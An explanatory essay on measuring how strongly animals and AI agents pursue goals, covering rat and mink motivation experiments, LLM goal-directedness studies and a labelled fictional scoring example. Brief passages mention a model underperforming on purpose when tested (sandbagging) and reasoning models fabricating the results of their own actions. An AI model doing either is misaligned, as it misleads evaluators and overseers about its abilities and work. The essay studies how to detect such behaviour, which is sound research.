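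Psychologists run similar tests on people. *A Review of Translational Behavioral Assays in Depression Research* describes a task in which people choose between 30 quick button presses with the index finger for $1.00 and 100 presses with the little finger of the weaker hand for $1.24 to $4.30. They see the chance of winning, such as 12, 50 or 88 per cent, before they choose. People who report getting less pleasure from life choose the hard option less often. The review also mentions a joystick task that showed no such difference in effort, so the result may depend on the kind of work.

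The method has two limits. First, the choice depends on the subject's own estimate of its chances, p, so an overconfident agent will persist longer than a well-informed one with the same goal. Letting both practise the detour and see their results should reduce this difference. Second, the method measures V in units of cost. If pushing a door is twice as hard for one animal as for another, the same door weight doesn't indicate the same V in both.

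Persistence is poor evidence of a strong goal when the subject loses nothing by continuing. If c is zero, the subject continues whenever p and V are above zero, so an outcome worth 0.01 produces as much persistence as one worth 10. An agent that loses nothing by calling a tool may call it a thousand times for almost any reason.

### Prices that animals paid

In the 1920s, psychologists at Columbia University began to measure how much pain rats would accept to reach food, water or a mate. *Animal Motivation* (Warden, 1931) describes their obstruction box, in which a tunnel with an electrified floor (475 volts, but only 0.047 milliamperes) separated the rat from what it lacked. The rat first crossed four times without a shock and once with one, so that it could learn what was on the far side and what the shock felt like. For the next 20 minutes, the experimenters counted its crossings. After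 each one, they gave it brief access to the food, water or mate and put it back at the start.

| What was on the far side | Condition with the highest score | Average crossings |
|---|---|---|
| The rat's own litter | Soon after birth | 22.4 |
| Water | One day without it | 20.4 |
| Food | Three days without it | 18.2 |
| A mate | One day without one (males), in heat (females) | 13.8 |
| A box to explore | Only one condition tested | 6.0 |

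Rats also crossed when they had little to gain. Well-fed rats crossed to food about 2.7 times, and males crossed to an empty compartment about three times, so the 6.0 crossings for exploring are less impressive than they look. The ranking of thirst above hunger is also uncertain, as Warden put the chance that it is real at 76 in 100.

The scores also show how hard it is to tell a weak drive from physical weakness or a shock that is harder to bear. Male rats averaged 19.1 crossings after four days without food but only about 9.8 after eight. For thirst, the average fell from 20.4 after one day to about 7.2 after six. Warden took the drives to be strongest at these peaks. But water seems unlikely to be worth less to a rat after six days without it than after one. The rats had probably become too weak to cross so often, or the shock had become harder to bear, although long deprivation may also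 dull the appetite.

Counting crossings at one fixed shock has another drawback. If a taste of food is worth one shock, the rat should keep crossing until time runs out or it no longer wants food. Otherwise, it should never cross. The count can rank outcomes, but to find out how strong a shock a rat will accept, the experimenter has to increase the shock.

*Progressive-ratio schedules* measure the strength of a reward by increasing the work required for it until the animal stops. Hodos (1961), in *Progressive ratio as a measure of reward strength*, trained four rats to press a lever and required a fixed number of additional presses for each successive reward. The number of presses in the last run a rat completed varied with the concentration and volume of the reward and with how deprived the rat was. Hodos and Kalman (1963), in *Effects of increment size and reinforcer volume on progressive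 ratio performance*, called the last completed run the "breaking point". They ended the session when a rat had not pressed for 15 minutes, a limit they admitted was arbitrary.

This breaking point corresponds to p × V, so it should shift when ability changes, and it does. Olarte-Sánchez, Valencia-Torres and colleagues (2015), in *Quantitative analysis of performance on a progressive-ratio schedule*, cite evidence that it changes with the kind of response the rat has to make and with the size of the steps. They therefore fitted a model to the whole session, in which the rate of pressing is

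rate = 1 / [δ × (1 + T/a)]

Here T is the time the previous reward took to earn, δ is the shortest time in which the rat can make a press, and *a* represents the reward's worth. In hungry rats working for corn oil after a drug-free injection, δ averaged 0.44 seconds and *a* averaged 70 seconds. Such a rat could press at most about 2.3 times a second, and would press half as fast when a reward took 70 seconds to earn.

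When the rats could eat freely in their home cages, *a* fell and δ did not change significantly, as we should expect if a full rat wants the reward less but can press as fast as before. Some sedating drugs instead raise δ, so a sedated rat may quit early even though it values the food as much as ever.

### What farmed mink would push for

Comparing several outcomes for the same subject is often easier than comparing subjects. If a mink has to push open the same weighted door to reach either a pool or a pile of toys, its strength and its dislike of pushing are the same for both. So if it will push more weight to reach the pool, it values the pool more than the toys.

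Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, used this to ask whether caged mink miss anything from the wild. According to their manuscript, *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, they housed eight males and eight females singly, each in a farm cage connected to seven compartments. Six held, respectively, a pool, a raised platform, novel objects such as traffic cones, a second nest of hay, toys and a plastic tunnel. The seventh was empty, to measure how much the mink valued extra space alone. They added 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.25 kilograms to the entrance doors, for a week at each weight, and recorded visits around the clock.

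They computed four measures for each compartment. The *reservation price* is the heaviest door the mink would push, much like a rat's breaking point. *Total expenditure* is the effort spent over the six weeks. *Consumer surplus* is the area under the curve of visits against price, which credits a mink for visits it would have paid more to make. The *price elasticity of demand* is the slope of that curve when both axes are logarithmic:

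E = change in log(visits) / change in log(price)

If doubling the door's weight cuts visits from 20 to 18, the elasticity of demand, E, is about −0.15. If it cuts them from 20 to 5, E is −2. An animal that gives up few visits as the door gets heavier has inelastic demand, which economists associate with necessities.

The pool ranked first on all four measures. Science News' *Consumer survey* reports that the mink pushed 17 per cent more weight in total to swim than to reach the hay, their second choice. When the researchers shut 14 mink out of the pool for a day, the stress hormone cortisol in their urine rose by 33.8 per cent, compared with 50.0 per cent when the researchers withheld food. Cortisol did not rise when they blocked the hay or the empty compartment.

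The manuscript reports no significant difference between the responses to losing food and losing the pool, but that conclusion is doubtful. The test statistic for the difference is 2.47, yet elsewhere the manuscript treats 2.45, apparently with the same number of animals, as significant at 0.03, so one of the figures must be wrong. The evidence that the pool matters to mink does not depend on this comparison.

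The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of price. *Is out of sight out of mind?* describes a later experiment in which six mink worked for food, a bath, a toy and contact with other mink. Sometimes they could see or smell what lay behind the door, and sometimes it was distant and screened off. Of five measures of motivation, only the reservation price, the maximum price paid, was the same in both conditions. The sample is small, but the result favours this measure, which the inequality also uses. For an AI agent, the equivalent precaution is to check whether it persists longer when the file it needs is listed on its screen.

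### A barrier that rats can climb but leave alone

A maze that Salamone and colleagues designed for rats separates ability, worth and cost better than any of these methods. *Dopamine, Effort-Based Choice, and Behavioral Economics* describes a T-shaped maze with four food pellets in one arm and two in the other. The experimenter can put a vertical barrier in the arm with four. Healthy rats mostly climb the barrier. Rats tend to take the two easy pellets after experimenters deplete their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, in a region called the nucleus accumbens. *A Neural Circuit Mechanism for the Involvements of Dopamine in Effort-Related Choices* sets out the conditions needed to interpret this result.

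| Arm with four pellets | Other arm | Healthy rats | Depleted rats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | Two pellets | Mostly climb | Mostly take the two pellets |
| No barrier | Two pellets | Mostly take the four | Mostly take the four |
| Barrier | Empty | Mostly climb | Mostly climb |

The bottom row shows that depleted rats can climb, since most do so when there is no other food, although the depletion made them slightly less likely to do so for a while. The middle row shows that they still prefer four pellets to two. *Adaptive effort investment in cognitive and physical tasks* uses the middle row to rule out motor problems, but a rat that couldn't climb would also behave normally there, because there is nothing to climb.

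If we assume that a rat that climbs always gets over the barrier, we can also use the rows to estimate how many pellets avoiding the climb is worth to it. A healthy rat climbs for four pellets even when it could have two without climbing, so avoiding the climb is worth less than two pellets to it. A depleted rat takes the two pellets, but it climbs for four when the alternative is nothing, so avoiding the climb is worth between two and four to it.

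A dopamine-depleted rat may still find the barrier no more costly than before but value each pellet less. A rat that valued all food half as much would still prefer four pellets to two. Feeding rats beforehand lowers the worth of food, but according to *Adaptive effort investment in cognitive and physical tasks*, its effects are very different from those of dopamine loss, which supports the cost explanation. However, Olarte-Sánchez and colleagues cite findings that dopamine-blocking drugs lower *a*, their measure of worth. Their equation has no term for the cost of pressing, so a rat that minded the work more would probably also have a lower measured *a*.

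Pain could also make an animal avoid a barrier. *Effects of chemotherapy on cognitive and physical effort-based decision-making tasks in rats* used barriers 10, 20 and 30 centimetres high. Because chemotherapy can damage the nerves in the feet, the study put a flat strip of the barrier's texture in the easy arm. Both arms were then about equally unpleasant to touch, so they differed mainly in the climb.

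### Persistence learned from earlier rewards

A subject's past can make it persist regardless of how much it values the outcome. Animals that earned food on only some attempts usually keep trying longer after the food stops than animals that earned it every time. Psychologists call this the partial-reinforcement extinction effect.

One explanation is that failure is weaker evidence of a change to a subject used to failing. If an act has worked nine times in ten, the chance of three failures in a row is 0.1³, or one in a thousand, so something has probably changed. If it has worked one time in four, the chance is 0.75³, or 42 per cent, and it takes 24 failures in a row to bring the chance down to about one in a thousand. A subject with the second history may therefore continue eight times as long as one with the first, although both want the outcome equally.

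An AI agent's training could easily affect how long it keeps trying. If many of its tools were unreliable during training, it may have learned that the fifth identical call often works. Locking the file for a cancelled subtask, such as the company logo, would help to show whether the agent retries out of habit. The experimenter can also give every subject the same recent history before the barrier goes up, with the same share of failed attempts.

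### Scoring a language model against its own abilities

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, applied the idea of measuring ability separately to eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and score it as

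GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result the model's abilities allow − random result)

A score of 1 means the model used its abilities fully, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A score above 1 means the researchers misjudged its abilities.

The researchers' tasks used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of the blocks. It could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the height. To find out how well each model could measure, the researchers gave it a separate task of measuring a single block and recorded the errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of that size and always chose the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights.

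Suppose there are five blocks. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5. Models X and Y both build towers averaging 16.5, but X measures well enough on its own to reach 17.3, while Y measures only well enough to reach 16.5.

GD of X = (16.5 − 15) / (17.3 − 15) = 0.65

GD of Y = (16.5 − 15) / (16.5 − 15) = 1

Their towers are equally tall, but only Y did all it could.

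In another task, the model knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible. In a third, it also had to build the towers, while the software replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted passages from Wikipedia as distractions. The last task combined all of this with measuring. Everitt and colleagues ran each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

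Most models fell short of 1, even with so few blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but went ahead without doing so. The researchers found that the longer record in the larger tasks didn't explain the drop.

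The score distinguished a model's ability from its use of that ability. No model did the building task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored very high on it because they built about as well in the full task as when they only had to build. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built almost perfectly in the separate building test but did no better than the other models in the full task, so they scored lower.

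The models ranked roughly the same in all four tasks, and two tests that resemble the animal work gave similar rankings. In one, a tower of 15 blocks fell partway through building and the model could rebuild it or give up, though the Gemini models did not fit the pattern in this test. In the other, the researchers counted how many times a model measured a single block before stopping. Each further measurement improves the estimate less, so the model gets less for each further effort, like a rat on a progressive-ratio schedule. For a block 8 centimetres high, the typical error of the average is 0.8 centimetres after one reading, 0.4 after four and 0.2 after sixteen. Weaker models sometimes got stuck in a loop of measuring, so Everitt and colleagues used the median and warned that the count doesn't show whether a model measures out of habit or deliberate effort.

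Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it performed well below what its measuring ability allowed.

GD corrects for ability (p) but doesn't separate the value of the goal (V) from the cost of pursuing it (c). Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. If so, each extra measurement has an unstated cost, and a model with a low score may have a weak goal or a strong bias against long answers. A natural follow-up would be to raise the cost of a measurement in steps, as in the mink experiment. The eight models are also old by now, and the researchers could not test reasoning models systematically because these often made up the results of their own actions.

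Arghal and colleagues, in their 2026 grid experiments, also warn that consistent failure may reflect a limit of ability. They used grids of matched difficulty but did not estimate a ceiling from subtasks. Their model's moves got steadily worse with distance from the goal, up to about 20 steps. Low ability explains this well, but a score like GD would have measured how much of the decline was due to low ability.

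### Giving an AI agent something to lose

A limit on steps makes them costly only when the agent needs them for something else. An agent with 40 steps and one job loses nothing by using all 40.

In the invoice example, the experimenter could give the agent 40 steps for two jobs, entering the March total and sorting a pile of 60 customer letters at one letter per step. After the folder locks, the agent can open the archive only by giving a "wait" command 5, 10 or 20 times, depending on the copy. Waiting takes no skill, so it raises c without changing p, whereas a longer maze would also change p. If the agent stops taking the detour at about 10 waits, and finds the invoices in 80 per cent of separate trials, the March total is worth about 10/0.8 = 12.5 sorted letters to it (ignoring the few steps needed to read the files).

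The instructions should not say how many letters the total is worth. If an agent is told that the total earns 15 points and each letter earns 1, it can work out the answer, and the result shows only that it can follow a scoring rule. A few copies of the task with the points stated are still useful as a check, because an agent that can't weigh the total against the letters when given the numbers won't do it sensibly without them.

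Another test is to cut the agent's budget. *Using economic techniques*, a conference abstract on the mink work, lists the effect of a cut in income among the measures of how much something matters. If an agent's budget falls from 40 steps to 20, it has to drop a job, and its choice is evidence of how it ranks its jobs.

Stated costs need more care because the agent may treat a statement in the prompt such as "Each file you open costs the company $5" as a cost, as a hint that it should stop, or as irrelevant. The experimenter can offer, in random order, two routes to the same invoices that differ only in stated price, and see whether the agent takes the cheaper one. The experimenter can also give separate copies of the agent only one route, with prices ranging across copies from one cent to $10,000.

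| Takes the cheaper of two equal routes | Persists less as the price rises | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The price works as a cost |
| Yes | No | The outcome outweighs every price tried, or the order to finish overrides the price |
| No | Yes | The agent may be reacting to the wording |
| No | No | The price is not a cost to the agent, so its persistence is no measure of V |

When an agent gives up at a high price, a sham control can help show whether the price itself put it off. Some copies see a notice that the system logs each file they open under code 5,000, while others face a price of $5,000. If both groups give up equally often, a large number near the word "file" is enough to put them off. It also helps to give the price real consequences within the task, by having the harness deduct each charge from a visible balance and switch off the other tools when the balance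 reaches zero. An agent that suspects a test may still treat the money as pretend, so it is safer to make the agent use extra steps or leave other work unfinished.

### When the direct test of ability misleads

The inequality treats p as fixed, but a subject that tries harder usually succeeds more often, and it will probably try harder for something it values. Suppose C manages the detour 35 per cent of the time in a direct test, where the detour doesn't lead to the outcome, but 70 per cent of the time when it does. If C gives up at a cost of 3.5, the direct test gives an estimate of 3.5/0.35 = 10, while the correct figure is 3.5/0.7 = 5. Low effort in the direct test makes the goal look stronger than it is.

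GD has the same weakness. If model X had measured carelessly in the separate test, its ceiling would have been lower and its score higher. A model that was equally careless throughout would look fully goal-directed. Everitt and colleagues assume that short subtasks need less motivation than long tasks, and argue that otherwise the models would have scored 1 or the length of the record would have explained the drop. Their results suggest that the models tried harder at measuring when it was the only job, but don't show that the models tried as hard as they could. They also grant that some agents might find the larger task more motivating.

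A model may also underperform on purpose when someone tests its abilities. It would then fail the separate detour test, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that it gave up because it lacked the skill, not because it chose to.

One remedy is to vary the incentive in the direct test. If C's success rate rises when more depends on the detour, the experimenter should keep raising the stakes until the rate levels off. The rat maze with an empty second arm works similarly, since a hungry rat there has a strong incentive to climb. With language models, the experimenter can encourage the model to "really go for it" in the subtasks as well as the main task. Success elsewhere is also evidence of ability, so an agent that found files in the same archive for another user can find them even if it scored poorly in the direct test.

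If doubts remain, the experimenter can treat the measured rate as a minimum. C's true p is then between 0.35 and 1. C continued at a cost of 3, so its V is above 3, and it stopped at 4, so its V is at most 4/0.35, or 11.4. By the same reasoning, B's V is between 3 and 4.4. The ranges overlap, so the experimenter can't conclude that C values the outcome more without evidence that C's success rate stays near 0.35 however much depends on it.

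## Scoring the trials, with a worked example

Suppose an agent gets round an obstacle in 34 runs out of 40. This is evidence that it pursues the outcome only if an agent that wasn't pursuing it would have succeeded less often. To score the trials, an experimenter needs to work out what both the proposed goal and each rival explanation predict. Researchers have proposed several formal ways to compare these explanations, most of which began as attempts to define an agent.

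### Comparing an agent with a device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from an idea of Daniel Dennett's. Physics is the easiest way to predict how a stone will fall, but the easiest way to predict a program that plays the board game go is to assume that it wants to win. They describe any system in both ways. A *device* is a rule that turns inputs into actions. An *agent* is a goal, plus the assumption that the system mostly takes the best action towards it. If both descriptions are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

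P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the probability that the agent models assign to the actions the system took, averaged over all the goals under consideration. M_d is the corresponding average for the device models.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on an object moving around a grid with four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. Their device models predicted each move from the previous move and the contents of the square ahead. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each kind of model assigned to the moves, so a lower figure means a better fit. The difference between two figures measures the evidence for one kind of model over the other in *natural-log units*, each of which multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

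| What the object did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 92.1 with one goal, 30.3 if the goal can change |

The bottom row shows that the result depends heavily on which models the experimenter includes. The device models beat agent models with a single fixed goal by 28 units, but agent models that allowed goals to change beat the device models by 34. Neither kind of model fits the random walk well, yet the formula gives a 92 per cent probability that the object is a device, because it divides all the probability between the two. Langosco and colleagues used this method on their small grid.

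### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, leave out the device models and compare the goal with random guessing. In their view, a system is goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that assuming it pursues that outcome helps to predict what it does. They don't assume that it pursues the outcome well. For each level of success the system could have, they take the most random behaviour that would achieve it, then use whichever of these models predicts the real behaviour best. The score, *maximum-entropy goal-directedness* or MEG, is

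MEG = average of [ln(model's probability of the action taken) − ln(1 / number of options)]

summed over the decisions in a run. In their example, a mouse smells cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model also gives that choice a probability of 0.8, so

MEG = 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because consistent avoidance is not random either.

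The score measures evidence that a system is pursuing a goal, so it is lower when the goal is easy to reach. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal region in a simulated grid, the best possible policy scored lower because more policies would have reached the goal without aiming for it. A system scores 0 for any outcome it can't affect.

The choice of outcome to score matters because any system that behaves in a fixed way gets the maximum score for pursuing its own actions. Scoring a language model on the text it writes would therefore tell us little. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system affects a later outcome only through an earlier one, it scores at least as high on the earlier one. An agent that files reports only so that the company gets paid therefore scores at least as high for filing as for payment, and the score can't show that filing is only a means. Everitt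 and colleagues object that work of this kind equates goal-directedness with performance, which arguably depends more on ability. Their own score, described earlier, measures ability separately.

### Whether the system would adapt

A rock that happens to fit a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as a valve could, but the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Discovering Agents* to argue against definitions that look only at what a system does. They define an agent as a system that would choose differently if its choices had different effects.

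Their mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can step left or right, but the ice sends it the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Stepping right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and stepping left with probability 0.3. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, or changes the ice so that the mouse usually slips the wrong way, a mouse that knows about the change should step left.

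Kenton and colleagues then cut the causal links one at a time. If the mouse's step no longer affects where it ends up, its choice should stop responding to the cheese's position. If the choice still responds, something other than the step's effect explains the response. To test whether the mouse values the square itself, the experimenter makes getting the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. A mouse that still changes its step when the ice changes cares about the square, not just the cheese.

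The system must be able to learn of each change, and the proof that the method works also assumes that agents always respond optimally. A thermostat fails the test because, if its heater began to cool the room, it would still switch the heater on when the room was cold. The thermostat together with its designers passes, since they would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues likewise say that a trained network with frozen weights usually isn't an agent, while the training process that produced it is. Language models are harder to classify because their weights are frozen, but they may adapt within a task when an experimenter tells them that an action now has a different effect.

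*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts this definition under the name *functional agency*. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like these could separate true goals from ones that fit only the situations already observed, but they leave this to future work. In 2026, Arghal and colleagues wrote that the field still had no established method for reliably attributing goals to AI agents.

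### An invented example

This example and its numbers are fictional. An agent must get a monthly report filed. In 40 runs, the usual upload form fails but another form works. In another 40 runs, a colleague has already filed the report, and the register shows this. The candidate end is that the report is on file once. The rival explanation is a learned routine of finishing the report and then submitting it through whatever form accepts it.

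| | Observed | Expected of an outcome-pursuer | Expected of a routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reroutes when the form fails | 34 of 40 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Stops when the report is on file | 12 of 40 | 0.90 | 0.25 |

The experimenter should measure the expected rates before the main runs. For the routine, the experimenter can use a sham change in which a colleague has filed a *different* report, and count how many copies stop anyway. For the outcome-pursuer, the experimenter can explicitly order some copies never to file a report twice, and count how many stop. This second rate shows how often the model stops when it has a reason to, so a model that often misreads registers won't be mistaken for one that isn't pursuing the outcome.

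If an agent does something in k runs out of n, and the routine predicts a rate of r while the outcome-pursuer predicts g, the evidence for the routine is

k ln(r/g) + (n − k) ln[(1 − r)/(1 − g)]

For the rerouting runs this is 34 ln(0.85/0.85) + 6 ln(0.15/0.15) = 0. Although the agent got round the obstacle 34 times, these runs favour neither explanation, and another thousand like them would not help. For the stopping runs it is

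12 ln(0.25/0.9) + 28 ln(0.75/0.1) = −15.4 + 56.4 = 41.0

The stopping runs favour the routine by about 41 natural-log units, or odds of roughly 7 × 10¹⁷ to 1. Someone who began with odds of a million to one in favour of the outcome-pursuer, or about 14 units, would still end up favouring the routine by about 27 units.

The other two measures agree. For MEG, we can treat each run as one choice between filing and not filing, and count it as correct if the report ends up on file once. The agent was correct in 85 per cent of the blocked runs, for a score of 0.27. With the stopping runs included, it was correct in 46 of 80 runs, or 57.5 per cent, and the score drops to 0.01. If the goal tested is instead "the agent has filed the report itself", the score over all 80 runs is 0.16, but that outcome is close to the agent's own action, and habits score well on such outcomes.

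To apply Kenton and colleagues' definition, we check whether the agent files less when filing no longer changes anything. Its filing rate falls 15 points, from 85 to 70 per cent. The standard error of that drop is about 9 points, so this is only weak evidence that the agent adapts. Runs with nothing changed would be a better baseline than the blocked runs.

### Changing the assumed rates

The size of the result depends on numbers the experimenter chose, so it helps to see how the 12 stops in 40 runs would score under other choices.

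| Outcome-pursuer stops | Routine stops | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 41.0 for the routine |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 38.0 for the routine |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 28.4 for the routine |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 13.3 for the routine |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.0 for the routine |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.6 for the routine |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 17.2 for the outcome-pursuer |

The result holds for almost any reasonable routine, but it weakens quickly if outcome-pursuers often fail to stop. In the bottom row, the routine is so rigid that 12 stops are nearly impossible. The outcome-pursuer therefore scores higher, although it also fits badly, since a stopping rate of 0.9 predicts 36 stops. As with Orseau and colleagues' random walk, the comparison only ranks the explanations it includes, so the experimenter should also check that the best one fits the data. In the main comparison it does, since a routine that stops a quarter of the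 time predicts 10 stops, close to the 12 observed.

An experimenter who doesn't know the routine's rate can average over every rate from 0 to 1, as Orseau and colleagues did with their agents' error rates. The average probability of a particular sequence with k stops in n runs is 1 / [(n + 1) × C(n, k)], where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. For 12 stops in 40 runs this is about 4.4 × 10⁻¹², compared with 2.8 × 10⁻²⁹ for an outcome-pursuer that stops at a rate of 0.9, so the data still favor the routine by 39.6 units. A more cautious analysis gives equal weight to every rate above one half for the outcome-pursuer and to every rate below one half for the routine. The data then favor the routine by only 5.2 units, or about 170 to 1, which is probably the figure to remember.

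Whether the agent saw the change can matter more than any of these rates. Suppose the logs show that it looked at the register in only 15 runs, including all 12 in which it stopped. Among those 15 runs, the original rates give

12 ln(0.25/0.9) + 3 ln(0.75/0.1) = −9.3

so the evidence now favours the outcome-pursuer, with the same 12 stops in 40.

The calculation also treats the runs as independent. If they were four copies each of ten scenarios, and copies of the same scenario always gave the same result, the experimenter would have only ten results and about 10 units instead of 41. The total could also change if a routine of this kind rarely found the other form, but the routine would have to reroute less than about 19 per cent of the time to cancel the 41 units.

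### Whether there is a goal to measure

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such score measures an objective property of the system. Several of their objections concern MacDermott and colleagues' mouse. If the grid contains no cheese, random wandering is as good a way to look for it as any other, so every mouse scores 0. If the cheese is a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, the mouse's choices again give no evidence of a goal. MacDermott and colleagues can reply that a score of 0 means a lack of evidence, which they say is not necessarily a lack of goals.

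The invented example resembles the black hole in that once a colleague has filed the report, it is on file whatever the agent does. An agent that cared only about the report being on file would have no reason to stop or to continue, so the assumed rate of 0.9 would have no basis. The test works only if filing twice does some harm or uses up something the agent needs. The experimenter could make a second filing overwrite the colleague's version with an error, or give the agent other work and a limit on steps.

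Rajcic and Søgaard also ask which goal the mouse is supposed to have. It might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and one can always describe the goal in more detail. They are right that no set of trials can rule out every finer version of a goal. But a trial can separate any two versions that predict different behaviour, and if two versions always predict the same behaviour, the choice between them will rarely matter to someone deciding whether to trust the agent.

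Their example of two mice is harder to answer. When each mouse's choice depends on the other's, the simple causal model no longer works, and methods from game theory become impractical as the number of choices grows. Kenton and colleagues analyse systems with several agents, but assume that the agents reach an equilibrium. In the filing example, the experimenter avoids the problem by scripting the colleague. The result then applies to an agent working with a scripted colleague, and the agent might behave differently with a colleague who reacts to it.

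They argue that looking inside the system doesn't escape these problems. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier reading the networks' weights could not tell which task each had learned. That is a good reason to be cautious about reading goals from weights, but it is little evidence against experiments that change a network's activity and watch what it does next.

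Rajcic and Søgaard seem right that a score describes the fit between a model and a system, and Orseau and colleagues, who call their own definition "relative", would agree. But some descriptions are still better than others, because the observer chooses the rates and the agent's behaviour can then prove them wrong. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools, provided that users state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. They prefer to observe agents in realistic simulations without trying to define the agents' goals. This would catch harmful behaviour that nobody had thought to test for. But unless someone closed the agent's usual route in the simulation, it would not show whether an agent that behaves well there would still do so without that route.

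### What behaviour leaves undetermined

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves a different kind of limit. Most of its theorems assume that the observer knows what the AI is trying to maximise, and that the AI correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where it was observed. Even then, the AI's behaviour there may not determine what it will do elsewhere, because different beliefs about how the world works can fit the same observations.

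One of their examples is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure also affects the disease. Suppose patients now take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. The table gives the chance of a good result under each of two models of the world that the AI might have learned.

| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | The AI would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| One possible world model | 0.2 | 0.8 | Treatment 1 |
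| Another possible world model | 0.8 | 0.4 | Treatment 0 |

Both models predict the same results for patients not on the drug, so no amount of data from those patients would show which treatment the AI will choose for the others. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns that something has changed but not how, an observer can't rule out any decision.

A hidden goal makes prediction harder still. If nothing links what the AI pursues to what the observer measures, its behaviour places no limit on what it will prefer in a new environment. If the two usually agree, its behaviour still sets some limits, but they are looser than when the observer knows the goal. Bellot and colleagues express these limits as the smallest advantage the AI could assign to one treatment over the other, where −1 means no information. For treatment 1 this is −0.4 when the observer knows the goal, and −0.64 when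 the AI's own measure of health is good in at least 90 per cent of the cases where the observer's is.

The best way to distinguish the two models in the table is to give patients the second drug and see which treatment the AI chooses. Bellot and colleagues prove that data from several environments give tighter limits than data from one, and a set of perturbations supplies such data. According to Arghal and colleagues, earlier work showed that an experimenter who can design the environments can in principle identify an agent's goal, if the agent is optimal, generalises perfectly and can see everything relevant. They think language-model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions.

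The theorems also suggest an explanation that the filing example has ignored. An agent may want the report on file but believe that the register is often wrong or that the office won't accept a colleague's submission. It would then file again in most runs, as a routine would. To tell the two apart, the experimenter could give some copies a confirmation that the office has accepted the report. If those copies stop far more often than the others, the agent's doubts explain much of the repeated filing. Some stranger belief could always explain the results, so the experimenter has to decide which beliefs are plausible enough to test and should make that decision clear to readers.

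### What to report

The write-up should name the candidate end and its rivals, the exact model, the prompt and the harness. It should give raw counts for every kind of run, including sham changes and other controls, and identify which runs share a scenario. It should give the source and date of the expected rates, since rates chosen after the results can produce almost any score. It should also report how often the agent saw the change and how much the conclusion changes under other reasonable rates. For the invented agent, assuming the logs show it read the register every time, a short statement might read as follows.

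> When the usual form failed, the agent used another form to file the report in 34 of 40 runs. When a colleague had already filed it, the agent read the register in all 40 runs but stopped in 12. We compared two explanations, a learned filing routine and the end "the report is on file once", using rates we fixed beforehand. The rerouting runs favour neither, and the stopping runs favour the routine by 41 natural-log units. If we assume only that an agent with that end would stop more than half the time and one with a routine less than half, the figure is 5. Both figures may be too high because some runs share a scenario. We did not test whether the agent doubted the register. We do not claim that the agent has no goals, or that it would file twice in other tasks or under other instructions.
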